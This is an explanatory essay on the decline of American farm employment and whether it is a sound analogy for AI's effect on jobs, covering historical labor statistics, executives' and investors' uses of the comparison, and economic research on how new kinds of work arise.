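# The decline of farm work as an analogy for AI's effect on jobs and society

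## What happened to farm work, and what the comparison claims

The farm transition is the long fall in agriculture's share of employment. Nearly every rich country has gone through it. Economists treat it as the first stage of structural transformation, the shift of workers and output from agriculture to industry and then to services. In the United States, most workers farmed in 1800 and between 1% and 2% do now, yet the country has no lasting mass unemployment. People cite this outcome when they discuss artificial intelligence (AI) because it suggests that if an economy could lose nearly all its farm jobs and still employ almost everyone who wants work, perhaps it can lose many office jobs too.

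### The share of Americans who farm

No single source covers the whole period. For the early decades, economic historians estimated the figures by multiplying the population of each group (free men, free women, children over ten, slaves) by the estimated share of that group who worked. Lebergott (1966), in *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, produced the series that became standard. Weiss (1992), in *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860*, re-estimated the years before the Civil War state by state. For recent years, the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes annual figures.

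| Year | Farm workers (millions) | Share of all workers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.3 | 74.4% | Weiss |
| 1860 | 6.3 | 55.8% | Weiss |
| 1900 | 11.7 | 40.2% | Lebergott |
| 1930 | 10.6 | 21.6% | Lebergott |
| 1960 | 6.0 | 8.1% | Lebergott |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 1.8% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 1.4% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The two historians counted workers aged ten and over, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people with jobs aged sixteen and over, so the figures in the table are not fully comparable. The mismatch is small: the Bureau's figure for 1952 is 10.8 percent, which falls between Lebergott's 12.0 percent for 1950 and 8.1 percent for 1960.

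The early figures are much less certain. For 1800 Lebergott first put 1.4 million farm workers in a labor force of 1.9 million, just under 74 percent. Paul David, another economic historian, cut the labor force estimate to about 1.7 million, Lebergott accepted the change, and the share rose to 83 percent. Weiss then returned it to 74 percent. Much of the disagreement between Lebergott and Weiss concerns slaves. Lebergott assumed that about nine in ten rural slaves over the age of ten did farm work, while Weiss used county returns for 1820 and 1840 and found about three in four. For 1850 and 1860 Weiss's share is higher, mainly because he moved some 600,000 people whom the census listed only as "laborer" into farming. Between 1800 and 1860 the farm share drops by thirty points in Lebergott's revised figures but by fewer than nineteen in Weiss's. Weiss's figures are more believable because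 they move with the share of Americans living in the countryside, while Lebergott's mostly do not.

Living on a farm is also different from working on one. In 1910, 32 million people lived on farms, 35 percent of the population, according to Olmstead's chapter *Agriculture* in *Historical Statistics of the United States*. Lebergott counts 11.8 million farm workers that year, 31 percent of the labor force. The farm population includes small children, grandparents and people who earn their living elsewhere. By 2002, 93 percent of farm households had income from off the farm, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005).

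Even today, the number of farm workers depends on the source. The Congressional Research Service's *How Many People Work in Agriculture in the United States?* (2025) cites 3.2 million farm operators from the 2022 Census of Agriculture, which includes hobby farmers and people who are largely retired, and 698,000 self-employed people who told a household survey in 2023 that agriculture was their main job. By any of the usual measures, farm work now makes up between 1 and 2 percent of employment, or slightly under 1 percent excluding the self-employed.

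As the middle column of the table shows, the number of American farm workers rose roughly ninefold between 1800 and its peak in 1910, even as their share of the labor force fell by more than half. Farm work shrank only relative to other work until the twentieth century, when the number of farm jobs began to fall.

### Why the share fell

Farmers came to produce far more per hour. According to Olmstead's chronology, growing an acre of wheat that yielded twenty bushels took fifty to sixty hours of labor in 1820, with a walking plow, a sickle and a flail. It took eight to ten hours by 1890, with horse-drawn machinery, and three or four by 1930, with a tractor and a combine. Over the twentieth century, the typical farm worker's output rose more than fifteenfold. Mechanization accounts for only part of that increase. Dimitri and colleagues also credit better seed and livestock, along with cheap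 fertilizer and pesticides. Olmstead adds that farmers now have far more schooling, so an hour of farm labor in 2000 is not equivalent to an hour in 1900.

Higher output per worker would not by itself have reduced the number of farmers. If people had wanted fifteen times as much food, they would have needed as many farmers as before. They did not want that much, and the regularity behind this is Engel's law, named after the German statistician Ernst Engel, who studied the budgets of Belgian working-class families in the 1850s. As Chai and Moneta (2010) word it in *Retrospectives*, the poorer a family is, the larger the share of its budget it spends on nourishment. Richer families spend more dollars on food, but their food spending rises more slowly than their income.

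The law holds both across households and over time. In 2024 the poorest fifth of American households spent an average of $5,498 on food, a third of their pre-tax income, while the richest fifth spent $16,989, or 6.4 percent of theirs, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises*. Between 1960 and 2011, real income per person rose by 141 percent but real food spending per person rose by only 33 percent, according to the agency's *Rising incomes in the last 50 years* (2012). The 33 percent overstates the gain to farmers because it includes restaurant meals, where much of the bill pays for cooking and service.

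A small example puts the two forces together. Take an economy of 100 workers, 60 of them farmers, each growing 10 units of food a year, so that the country eats 600 units. Over some decades output per farmer quadruples, to 40 units. People grow richer and want half as much food again, 900 units. Now divide:

900 units ÷ 40 units per farmer = 22.5 farmers

Farm jobs have fallen from 60 to 22.5, a loss of 62.5 percent, in a country that eats better than ever. In general, the number of farm jobs is multiplied by the ratio of demand growth to growth in output per farmer, which here is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375. If demand had grown sixfold, the same rise in productivity would have left the country with 90 farmers, 50 percent more than at the start. The United States before 1910 looked more like this second case. Lebergott attributes the growth of farm employment from 1840 to 1860 mainly to the huge increase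 in population, and the growth over the next twenty years to new foreign markets for American wheat.

Economists call a technology a substitute if it reduces demand for a worker's labor and a complement if it raises that demand. The same machine can be either, depending on the demand for what it helps produce and on the worker's job. A reaper that lets one man do the work of four is a substitute for farm labor when people want only a little more grain, but it can be a complement when the market for grain is growing fast enough. The combine reduced demand for men with sickles and raised demand for mechanics who could repair it.

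Workers also left farms because employers elsewhere wanted to hire them. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011), in *Structural Change Out of Agriculture*, distinguish a "push", in which better farm technology combined with Engel's law releases workers, from a "pull", in which better industrial technology draws them away. Using data on twelve industrialized countries, they find that the pull dominated until 1920 and the push later. The Great Depression gives a rough idea of what happens when the pull fails. Between 1931 and 1933, when farms still had their tractors but jobs in town were scarce, three quarters of a million more people moved to farms than left them, according to Olmstead's figures.

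### Where the workers went

The common description of this change as a move "from farm to factory" is at best half right. On Lebergott's figures, manufacturing employed 22 percent of American workers in 1910 and 23 percent in 1960, while agriculture's share fell from 31 percent to 8 percent. Factories added nearly nine million workers over that period, but the labor force grew by almost thirty-seven million, and most of the growth was in other sectors. Carter's *Labor*, another chapter of *Historical Statistics*, uses a different series in which manufacturing peaks at 34 percent in 1950, which still leaves two thirds of workers outside manufacturing.

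Much of the work that replaced farming was in services. According to Carter, clerical and sales workers grew from 3.4 percent of the labor force in 1870 to 25.6 percent in 1990, and service workers other than domestic servants grew from 1.4 to 12.8 percent. By 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing had fallen to 7.4 percent of employment, while private health care and social assistance alone accounted for 13.7 percent.

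Some of the work that left farms stayed in the food business. Kassel (2023), in *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*, counts 22.1 million full- and part-time jobs connected with food and agriculture in 2022, of which about 2.6 million were on farms. Farm households used to do some of the work now done off the farm. Carter describes the Swaynes, who farmed in Chester County, Pennsylvania, in the later eighteenth century: she churned butter and made cheese for the local market, and he made saddle frames. Statisticians today would classify a creamery and a saddle workshop as manufacturing.

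Shares of employment do not show what happened to individual workers. If a farmer stays on his land until he dies and his daughter becomes a typist, the farm share still falls. Immigrants and women entering paid work also filled many of the new jobs, and many of them had never worked on an American farm. The figures above fit both the claim that farm workers found other jobs and the separate claim that their children did.

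### The lump of labor fallacy

An economy doesn't have a fixed amount of work to do, so the example of the 60 farmers doesn't mean that 37.5 people must now be idle. Economists use the term "lump of labor fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that the amount is fixed and that whatever a machine does leaves less for people.

That reasoning leaves out the money households save, and then spend on other things, when food takes less labor to grow and competition lowers its price. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on food* (2006), American households spent $42.50 of every $100 on food in 1901 and $13.10 a century later. The difference of about $29 went to things like housing, medical care and travel, which took workers to provide. Employment in the United States grew from under 2 million in 1800 to more than 163 million in 2025. Population growth explains most of that increase,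 but the labor force also grew as a share of the population, from a little over 35 percent in 1800 to about 51 percent in 2000, according to Carter.

The fallacy is real, and people who worry about machines have often committed it. But pointing it out only refutes the claim that the amount of work is fixed. It doesn't show that the new work will come soon, nearby, or at the old wage, or even that people will do it. Dimitri and colleagues count 21.6 million work animals on American farms in 1900 and 3 million horses and mules in 1960. The amount of pulling and hauling grew enormously over that time, but engines took it over from the animals.

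### The comparison as an argument

Speakers who compare AI with the decline of farming rarely spell out the steps. Written down, the reassuring version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New technology took over most of the work that people once did.
2. People found other work, and mass unemployment did not become permanent.
3. AI is similar to farm mechanization in the ways that mattered for this result.

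Therefore, people whose work AI takes over will find other work too.

This is an argument from analogy, so the premises can make the conclusion more likely but cannot guarantee it. The first premise is close to true but imprecise. Most Americans farmed in 1800, and machines, seed and chemicals eventually took over most of their work. But farmers were already a minority of the labor force by 1892, when John Froelich built the first successful gasoline tractor. The American record therefore cannot show what happens when tractors arrive in a country where most people still farm.

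The second premise is true of the country as a whole, but it doesn't specify whether the people who found work were the displaced (those who had lost a job or livelihood because a machine or system now did the work) or their grandchildren. It also doesn't specify how long they waited or what they earned.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which is too vague to assess until someone specifies which ways mattered. The history suggests several. Demand for other things kept growing after demand for food leveled off. Farm machines could not also do the jobs that were opening in shops, offices and hospitals. And people leaving the land, or their children, had time to learn those jobs. Erik Hurst, an economist at the University of Chicago, has a similar list. In a talk described in Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*, he asks whether a new technology complements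 workers or substitutes for them, whether displaced workers' skills transfer, what stands between them and the growing sectors, and how fast the change comes. He judges the tractor fairly favorably on these questions, because the gap in skills was small and the timing was good enough for farmers to move into manufacturing. He and his colleague Sanjog Misra are less sure about AI, partly because a system that helps a worker today may be able to replace that worker after the next improvement.

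People who think the comparison fails accept the first two premises and reject the third. Someone can also accept all three and take no comfort from them, because if AI is like farm mechanization, the forecast includes whatever happened to the people who were farming when the machines came.

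## Who compares AI to the decline of farm work, and how often

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often executives, bankers or politicians compare AI with the decline of farm work. Writers on the subject give impressions instead. Solmaz (2026), in *The farming analogy for AI doesn't hold up*, starts by observing that people like the analogy. The writer Cal Newport says that the leaders of AI companies often compare their technology to industrial automation, by which he means machines that replaced muscle in general, not just on farms. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, list the printing press, electricity and steam power as common comparisons and do not mention farming, but their subject is culture and knowledge, and farming tends to come up in discussions of jobs.

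### Counts that come close

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) is the closest thing to a systematic study of executives. Pérez-Urbina listed nineteen people with power over how AI is funded and built, including the heads of the largest AI companies and the venture capitalists behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2025 he gathered 32 of their essays, opinion pieces and book chapters, kept fourteen (two each by seven authors), and labeled individual sentences by type of claim. In ten of the fourteen texts, the writer both promises a near-utopian future and treats technology as the main driver of progress.

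His scheme has no label for historical analogies. A sentence about farmers who found other work might fall under "justification", but that label also covers appeals to overriding benefits and to the necessity of progress, so the farm comparisons can't be separated out. He also left out most spoken material, which includes much of what executives say, and his collection ends before the essays by Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg that made the farm comparison familiar. One of the fourteen texts, Khosla Ventures' *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* by the investor Vinod Khosla, does make the comparison.

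Larger collections exist, but the people who built them were not counting comparisons to farm work. Mitchell (2025), in *AI tops CEO earnings calls as bubble fears intensify*, reports that a firm examined around 10,000 earnings calls and found that AI was the most discussed topic in the last quarter of 2025. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers speeches in 33 parliaments. It uses dictionaries in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, then keeps the 5,317 that connect AI with work, 3,076 of them directly. Somebody could search those speeches for farmers and tractors and report what percentage mention them.

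Methods for counting how often people make such a comparison are well established. For *Contending Frames*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology labeled a sample of 10,000 news articles and used what they learned to write search queries. They then tracked phrases that cast AI as a race or a gold rush in American news from 2012 to 2020. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 studies that compare AI with nuclear technology.

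Anyone counting how often people compare AI to the decline of farm work would first have to decide which comparisons to include. Some speakers cite the fall in farm employment as evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Others only use a farmer as a character, as in the best-known examples.

### Altman's two farmers

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has twice talked about a farmer, both times without describing anyone leaving a farm. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, he imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who looks at modern work and sees "fake jobs", games that people play because they have plenty to eat. Altman hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and he has no doubt that they will feel important to the people doing them.

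Earlier in the post, he expects "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", but also expects the world to grow rich so quickly that it can consider policies it never could before. He writes that, if history is any guide, people will find new things to do and want, citing the change in jobs after the industrial revolution. He adds that people care about other people and not very much about machines, which he considers a lasting advantage over AI.

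The farmer example has a narrower purpose, which is to answer someone who can't believe that anybody would pay for the future work being described. A farmer in the year 1025 would have wrongly thought the same about a tax accountant's work. This is a fair reply to an argument from lack of imagination, but it gives no reason to think that the future jobs will exist, or that people rather than machines will do them.

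In October 2025, Rowan Cheung, the founder of an AI newsletter, raised another farmer comparison when he interviewed Altman at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says If Jobs Gets Wiped Out, Maybe They Weren't Even*, Cheung said that a farmer fifty years ago would probably not have believed that the internet would create a billion jobs, but that AI might threaten a billion knowledge workers before the new jobs arrive. Altman replied that the farmer would probably look at what he and Cheung do and say "that's not real work". He explained that farmers keep people alive, and that by that standard modern jobs look like a way to fill time. This made him "a little less worried" but "more worried in some other ways". He was willing to bet that human drives would not change, and thought people would find plenty to do.

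Altman attributed the judgment about real work to an imaginary farmer, and it covered Altman's own job as well as Cheung's. Landymore's headline instead presents Altman as suggesting that the jobs AI wipes out may never have been real work, and the headline on TechRadar's *Worried about AI taking your job?* is much the same. Both headlines omit the part about being more worried. TechRadar's writer also credits Altman with the point that AI will replace repetitive tasks more than whole professions, but quotes no remark in which he makes it.

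A better complaint is that Altman didn't answer the question. Cheung had asked about the time between losing the old jobs and getting the new ones, and a farmer's opinion of the new jobs is irrelevant to how long people wait for them. Landymore makes the related objection that the head of the company building the technology should know more about its effects than a farmer knew about the internet.

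The date in Cheung's story is also a problem. Fifty years before DevDay was 1975, when more than nine in ten American workers did something other than farm. Lebergott's figures show 8.1 percent of American workers farming in 1960, and Khosla Ventures gives 4 percent for 1970. An American farmer in 1975 had a bank manager and an insurance agent, and probably relatives who worked in offices. He might well have doubted a forecast about the internet, but the insurance agent would have doubted it too. Cheung didn't say where his farmer lived, and the story would better suit a farmer in much of Asia or Africa, where most people still worked the land in 1975. Altman's version avoids the problem because his farmer is medieval.

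### Farming as reassurance

Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has used the farm transition twice, a year apart, in almost the same sentence but for different purposes. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that 90 percent of people were farmers as recently as 200 years ago, and that technology has since freed people to spend more time on creativity, culture, relationships and enjoying life. That essay is about how people live and does not forecast employment. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026, repeats the 90 percent figure in a section on job growth, as one of the reasons to expect "an abundance of jobs", but replaces "200 years ago" with "before the industrial revolution".

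Zuckerberg gives no source for the 90 percent, and the change of date helps him. Two hundred years before the first essay was 1825, and even the highest estimate of the American farm share in 1800 is below 90 percent. He wrote "people", so he may have meant the whole world. But Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence* reports him comparing the 90 percent with fewer than 2 percent today, which is roughly the American share and far below the world's. A fall from about 70 percent to under 2 would have supported his point just as well.

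Press coverage of Zuckerberg's second essay was imprecise about what he conceded. Fore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an 'abundance of jobs'*, reports him acknowledging that AI could bring a "difficult period" for workers. In the essay, those words describe what other people fear, and Zuckerberg replies that no rule requires automation to outpace people's abilities. He does say adapting will be challenging. He also expects a much harder transition if the laboratories that concentrate on automating knowledge work take the lead, and a better one if everybody has the kind of personal assistant Meta is building. The farm transition does not support this expectation, because how farm workers fared did not depend on which tractor company led the market.

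Banks make a more conventional version of the argument. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, describes a Bank of America research report of April 28, 2026, in which the bank's researchers say that the "Armageddon narrative" about AI fits badly with economic theory and with the evidence so far. Their examples include agriculture, which employed roughly 40 percent of Americans in the early 1900s and employs 1 percent now. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), who studied almost 150 years of American employment, give nearly the same figures.

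The bank's economists are more cautious than the headline suggests. They count about 840 million jobs worldwide, one in four, as exposed to generative AI, but expect it to assist more workers than it replaces. They make an exception for agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), which they call "more structurally disruptive" and describe as "AI as worker itself". They worry about lasting damage to mid-career workers whose skills become outdated, and want governments to consider wage insurance and better unemployment benefits.

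Lichtenberg mentions a stranger version by Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat. Lee credits flash freezing, which Clarence Birdseye developed commercially in the 1920s, with cutting farm labor from 30 or 40 percent of the American workforce to between 2 and 5 percent. This is wrong, because the farm share was falling long before Birdseye started, and freezing only preserves food already grown. Lee needed an invention with a date and an inventor, but no single invention caused the decline of farm work.

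### Farming as a warning

Khosla draws the opposite lesson from nearly the same numbers. In his essay for Khosla Ventures, which Fortune (2024) covered that September, he says that more than 40 percent of the American labor force worked in agriculture in 1900 and 4 percent in 1970. He stresses that the decline took three generations. He argues that AI will move much faster and will therefore be more disruptive. He also doubts that retraining will help as it did before, because AI may surpass human abilities as well as add to them. He expects AI to be able to do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs within 25 years.

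He nonetheless expects AI to create enough abundance to pay everyone a basic income. He calls regulation that slows AI too great a risk, and thinks most people will be glad to be rid of jobs they dislike, such as farm work in extreme heat. He warns about the ten to twenty-five years before that abundance arrives.

Programmers apply the comparison to their own trade. In *A tractor is a great parallel to AI*, a developer writing at levels.io says that farming employed 70 to 90 percent of people 150 years ago and employs 1 percent today, and concludes that companies may need a tenth or a hundredth as many developers. The developer adds that the work might instead become more advanced and keep everyone busy, but that this "didn't happen with agriculture". The starting figure is too high for the United States, where around half of workers farmed in the 1870s, but the reasoning doesn't depend on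 it.

Solmaz also takes the analogy as a threat to programmers, and rejects it. He argues that land is limited while software can expand without end, so what happened to farmhands is a poor guide to what will happen to developers. He is right that the two cases may differ, but wrong about why. Farmers lost their jobs because people's appetite for food is limited, and more land would not have increased it. For programmers, the equivalent question is whether customers will want ten times as much software once each developer can produce ten times as much.

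These writers and the executives agree on what happened to farming. An executive who points out that the country found other work is talking about all workers, while a programmer who notices that farms didn't hire everyone back is talking about one occupation, so both can be right. Qadri and colleagues complain that people who draw historical analogies for AI rarely say which property of the old technology the comparison depends on. People who use the farming analogy often don't say whose jobs they mean, either.

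### The documented cases

The table lists cases with an identifiable speaker, including an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that Fortune (2026) summarized in May.

| Date | Speaker and venue | What the speaker said about farming | Use and conclusion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Vinod Khosla, essay | Over 40% of US labor in 1900, 4% by 1970, "three generations" | Warning: AI will be faster and more disruptive | Khosla Ventures |
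| June 2025 | Sam Altman, blog post | A farmer from a thousand years ago would say "we have fake jobs" | Unreal work: future jobs will look fake to us and matter to those who hold them | Altman |
| July 30, 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, essay | "As recently as 200 years ago, 90% of people were farmers" | Reassurance: technology frees people for pursuits they choose | Meta |
| October 2025 | Rowan Cheung, DevDay interview | A farmer "fifty years ago" would not have believed in internet jobs | Mixed: new jobs are hard to foresee, and old ones may go first | Landymore |
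| October 2025 | Sam Altman, in reply | The farmer would say "that's not real work" | Unreal work: people will find plenty to do | Landymore |
| April 28, 2026 | Bank of America, research report | About 40% of Americans in the early 1900s, 1% now | Reassurance: "Adaptability is the new job security" | Lichtenberg |
| By May 2026 | Tom Lee, Fundstrat | Frozen food cut farm labor from 30–40% to 2–5% | Reassurance: the economy came out ahead | Lichtenberg |
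| May 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz, essay | Mechanization removed about a third of US employment | Reassurance: workers moved into new industries | Fortune |
| August 10, 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, essay | "Before the industrial revolution, 90% of people were farmers" | Reassurance: jobs will be abundant | Meta |
| Undated | Developer, blog post | 70–90% of people 150 years ago, 1% today | Warning: firms may need far fewer programmers | levels.io |

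Five of the ten cases are reassuring, but that is no evidence that half of all such comparisons are. The table doesn't include every comparison or count how often people discussed AI and jobs. If each of the nineteen people on Pérez-Urbina's list spoke or wrote about AI and jobs twenty times in 2025, there would be 380 occasions. The table has three cases from that year by people on his list, so they would have made the comparison at least 0.8 percent of the time. The true rate could be many times higher, because nobody has checked the other 377 occasions.

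The cases are also the ones that were easy to find. Reporters wrote up the DevDay exchange because the phrase "real work" annoyed people, and a less provocative comparison to farming would have gone unnoticed. Three of the table's ten rows rest on Fortune articles, and Zuckerberg's two rows are nearly duplicates. The table includes no politicians, and it leaves out Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Elon Musk. Any of them may have made the comparison many times. The table does establish that prominent people use the same history for opposite purposes, since one example of each purpose is enough to show it.

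### What the speakers have to gain

Most of these speakers make money from AI, and both the comforting and the alarming version of the analogy can serve them. The comforting version helps with a hostile public. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Altman discussed AI's poor public standing and complained that almost every company that lays people off now blames AI. Meta has a more specific interest. Soon after mentioning farmers in the 2025 essay, Zuckerberg predicts that people will spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", which would benefit a company that sells advertising on social networks. Fortune (2025) noted that this prediction closely fitted Meta's existing business. The 2026 essay does not contain the word "advertising" in its 6,542 words, according to the trade publication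 PPC Land.

Warnings about job losses can attract customers and investors, because a machine that can do most jobs is worth more than one that helps with a few. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*, reports the criticism that American executives use such warnings to make their models seem stronger. Khosla had already invested in OpenAI when he published his forecast. At the same March summit on infrastructure investment, Altman said that many workers would find it hard to "outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI, and that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment". He had said in December that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer".

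According to Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*, technology executives switched from alarm to reassurance within a few months in 2026. They may have changed their tone because the public was angry, or because the mass layoffs some of them had predicted had not happened. A speaker's financial interest doesn't make the comparison with farm work wrong, since anyone can check the recorded fall in farm employment.

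## The view that AI will lead to new work, as mechanization did

Most people who cite farming as reassurance devote a sentence or two to it. The fullest version of the argument is *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, a May 2026 essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, identifies the author as David George, a general partner at the firm. George argues against the prediction of permanent, economy-wide unemployment. He accepts that AI will eliminate some jobs, expects "painful transitions", and supports retraining.

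### The Andreessen Horowitz essay

George accuses people who predict mass unemployment of the lump of labor fallacy and argues that people's wants keep growing. Almost a century ago, John Maynard Keynes predicted that automation would bring a fifteen-hour working week. George writes that automation did free up the labor, but people found other productive uses for it.

He then argues that when an important input gets cheaper, products that were once too expensive to make become viable, and people buy more. Economists call the extreme case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Cheap fossil fuel put whalers and woodchoppers out of business, but it also led to plastics. George expects cheap cognition to have similar effects. In a footnote he admits that demand for some goods runs out, since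 few households want a third car, but he finds it absurd to think demand for cognition is near its limit when so much remains to be done in robotics, space and biotechnology.

Farming is his first historical example. As its share of employment shrank, farm output almost tripled, and the workers moved into "previously unimagined industries, factories, stores, offices, hospitals, labs" and eventually software. He makes the same argument about spreadsheets. The country lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts.

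The farm example supports his point about wants much better than his point about cheap inputs, because the new jobs came from demand for things other than food. If AI does to legal research what the tractor did to wheat farming, most legal researchers could lose their jobs even if total employment did not fall.

"Previously unimagined" is also an exaggeration. Factories, shops, offices and hospitals all existed in 1900, so a farmer's son who moved to town in 1920 could easily have found a job his father had heard of.

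David Autor, an economist at MIT, makes the argument more carefully in a talk transcribed by Amara. He agrees that an industry can become so productive that it needs few workers, as farming did. But he says this "has never been true about the economy as a whole".

### How economists count new work

Published statistics sort workers into a few hundred broad occupations, which makes new specialties hard to see. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using an internal Census Bureau index of about 35,000 job titles, a method the economist Jeffrey Lin had pioneered. Census staff use the index to classify what people write on their forms. If a title that fits nothing in the index keeps turning up, managers consider adding it.

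The researchers compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 and discarded titles that only reworded existing ones. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed. The new titles include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and sommelier (2010). Restaurants employed sommeliers long before 2010, but too few for the Bureau to list them separately.

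The index doesn't list how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that every title within an occupation employs the same number. If an occupation has 200 titles and ten are new, 5 percent of its workers count as doing new work. By this method, about 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. George probably has this result in mind when he writes that most of the "new jobs created since 1940" didn't exist in 1940, but the study's figure is a share of all jobs in 2018, not of jobs added since 1940.

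The 60 percent is probably too high. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), the same team counted workers directly, using the job descriptions that individuals wrote on confidential census surveys between 2011 and 2023. They found 18.3 percent of workers in titles introduced since 1970, while the older method gives about one in three. If the older method overstated the figure since 1940 by the same proportion, the true share would be about 33 percent. The error may be smaller, because new titles take time to attract workers and those from the 1940s have had decades to do so. The direct count may also be a little low, because the researchers treated doubtful matches as old work.

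The gap is even wider for 1950. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the 2024 study's data to show that job titles added in the 1940s account for 26.7 percent of labor in 1950. That figure is high partly because the Census Bureau had reorganized its index. The direct count puts only 7.2 percent of workers in job titles added since 1930.

Even the lower figures are good evidence for George's side, because nearly one American worker in five has a job title that was not in the 1970 census index. Esposito and Zhang find a similar pattern among employers. Firms with employees before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs over the next twenty years, while firms that first hired in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people by 1998, or 42 percent of everyone on a payroll. A forecast based only on the employers of 1977 would have missed all of the growth. New firms don't always offer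 new kinds of work, though, since a new restaurant still hires waiters.

### Whether new work kept pace after 1980

A large number of new jobs doesn't show that new work made up for automation. To compare the two, Autor and colleagues matched the text of American patents issued from 1920 to 2018 with occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the official description of a worker's tasks. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing, for example, matched the tasks of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled the job titles in the census index, which describe what workers produce. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the occupation that includes nail technicians. A patent could count as both.

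Occupations with more augmentation patents gained jobs and new titles, while those with more automation patents lost jobs. Automation patents did not predict where new titles would appear. To test whether the patents caused these changes, the researchers used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later ones. The table gives their estimates of how much employment in an occupation changes per decade when its exposure to each kind of patent rises by 10 percent.

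| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more augmentation | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| 10% more automation | −0.28% | −0.51% |

After 1980, automation appears to have destroyed more jobs for a given amount of patenting than before, and augmentation to have created fewer. The estimates for the earlier period are imprecise, and automation's effect in that period could easily have been zero, so the table alone can't establish the change. Simpler correlations, which have smaller margins of error, also suggest it. The researchers still consider their measures too new to settle whether automation has sped up.

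The kind of new work changed as well. Before 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, it has been mainly in the professions for college graduates and in low-paid personal and health services for people without a college education.

These results count against the idea that automation produces new work by itself. Automation didn't create new job titles in the occupations it affected. New titles came from other inventions and rising demand. But the study compares occupations with one another, so it can't rule out that automating one occupation made consumers richer and created titles in another. The savings from cheap food helped pay for hospitals in this way.

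### Jobs nobody can name yet

George says pessimists fail to imagine new kinds of work. In 2000, he writes, it was easy to picture travel agents losing their jobs but much harder to picture an industry that moves companies' computing to the cloud.

He is right that our inability to name future jobs is weak evidence that there won't be any. Suppose that if plenty of new jobs are coming, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody today can name most of them, and that if none are coming, the chance is 100 percent. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally likely, and then learns that nobody can name the jobs, should raise their estimate of the chance that no new jobs are coming from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

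History suggests that it is reasonable to expect AI to lead to new work. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright listed their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle". In 1910 they wrote "Inventor, aeroplane", and the Census Bureau added airplane designer to its index of occupations in 1950. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, a 2015 paper by David Autor, quotes a warning from 1961 that new industries had few jobs for the unskilled and semiskilled workers whom automation was displacing. Such worries led President Lyndon Johnson to appoint a commission in 1964. The American economy went on to add tens of millions of jobs, although the warning seems more accurate about which workers would struggle after 1980.

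But the same reasoning doesn't support George either. If nobody could name the new jobs whether or not they were coming, being unable to name them is no reason to expect them. His evidence has to come from the record of jobs appearing in the past.

Much of that work was also less surprising than the Wright brothers' work. Autor and colleagues note that new job titles often describe a small trade that has grown, such as nail care, or a new skill within an old trade, such as wiring solar panels. A forecaster today could list some candidates for such work and ask whether AI will be able to do it too.

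### Total employment and individual workers

When he discusses travel agents, George blurs the difference between total employment recovering and displaced workers finding new jobs. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, and he says the agents who left found work elsewhere. His evidence is that the share of Americans with jobs, adjusted for aging, is about the same as it was then. But that share would also be the same if many former agents had never worked again and other people had taken jobs instead.

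He adds that average pay at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of overall average earnings in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. That average excludes everyone who lost a job there. According to research that Autor and colleagues cite, shrinking occupations also tend to keep their more experienced and better-paid workers, so average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise.

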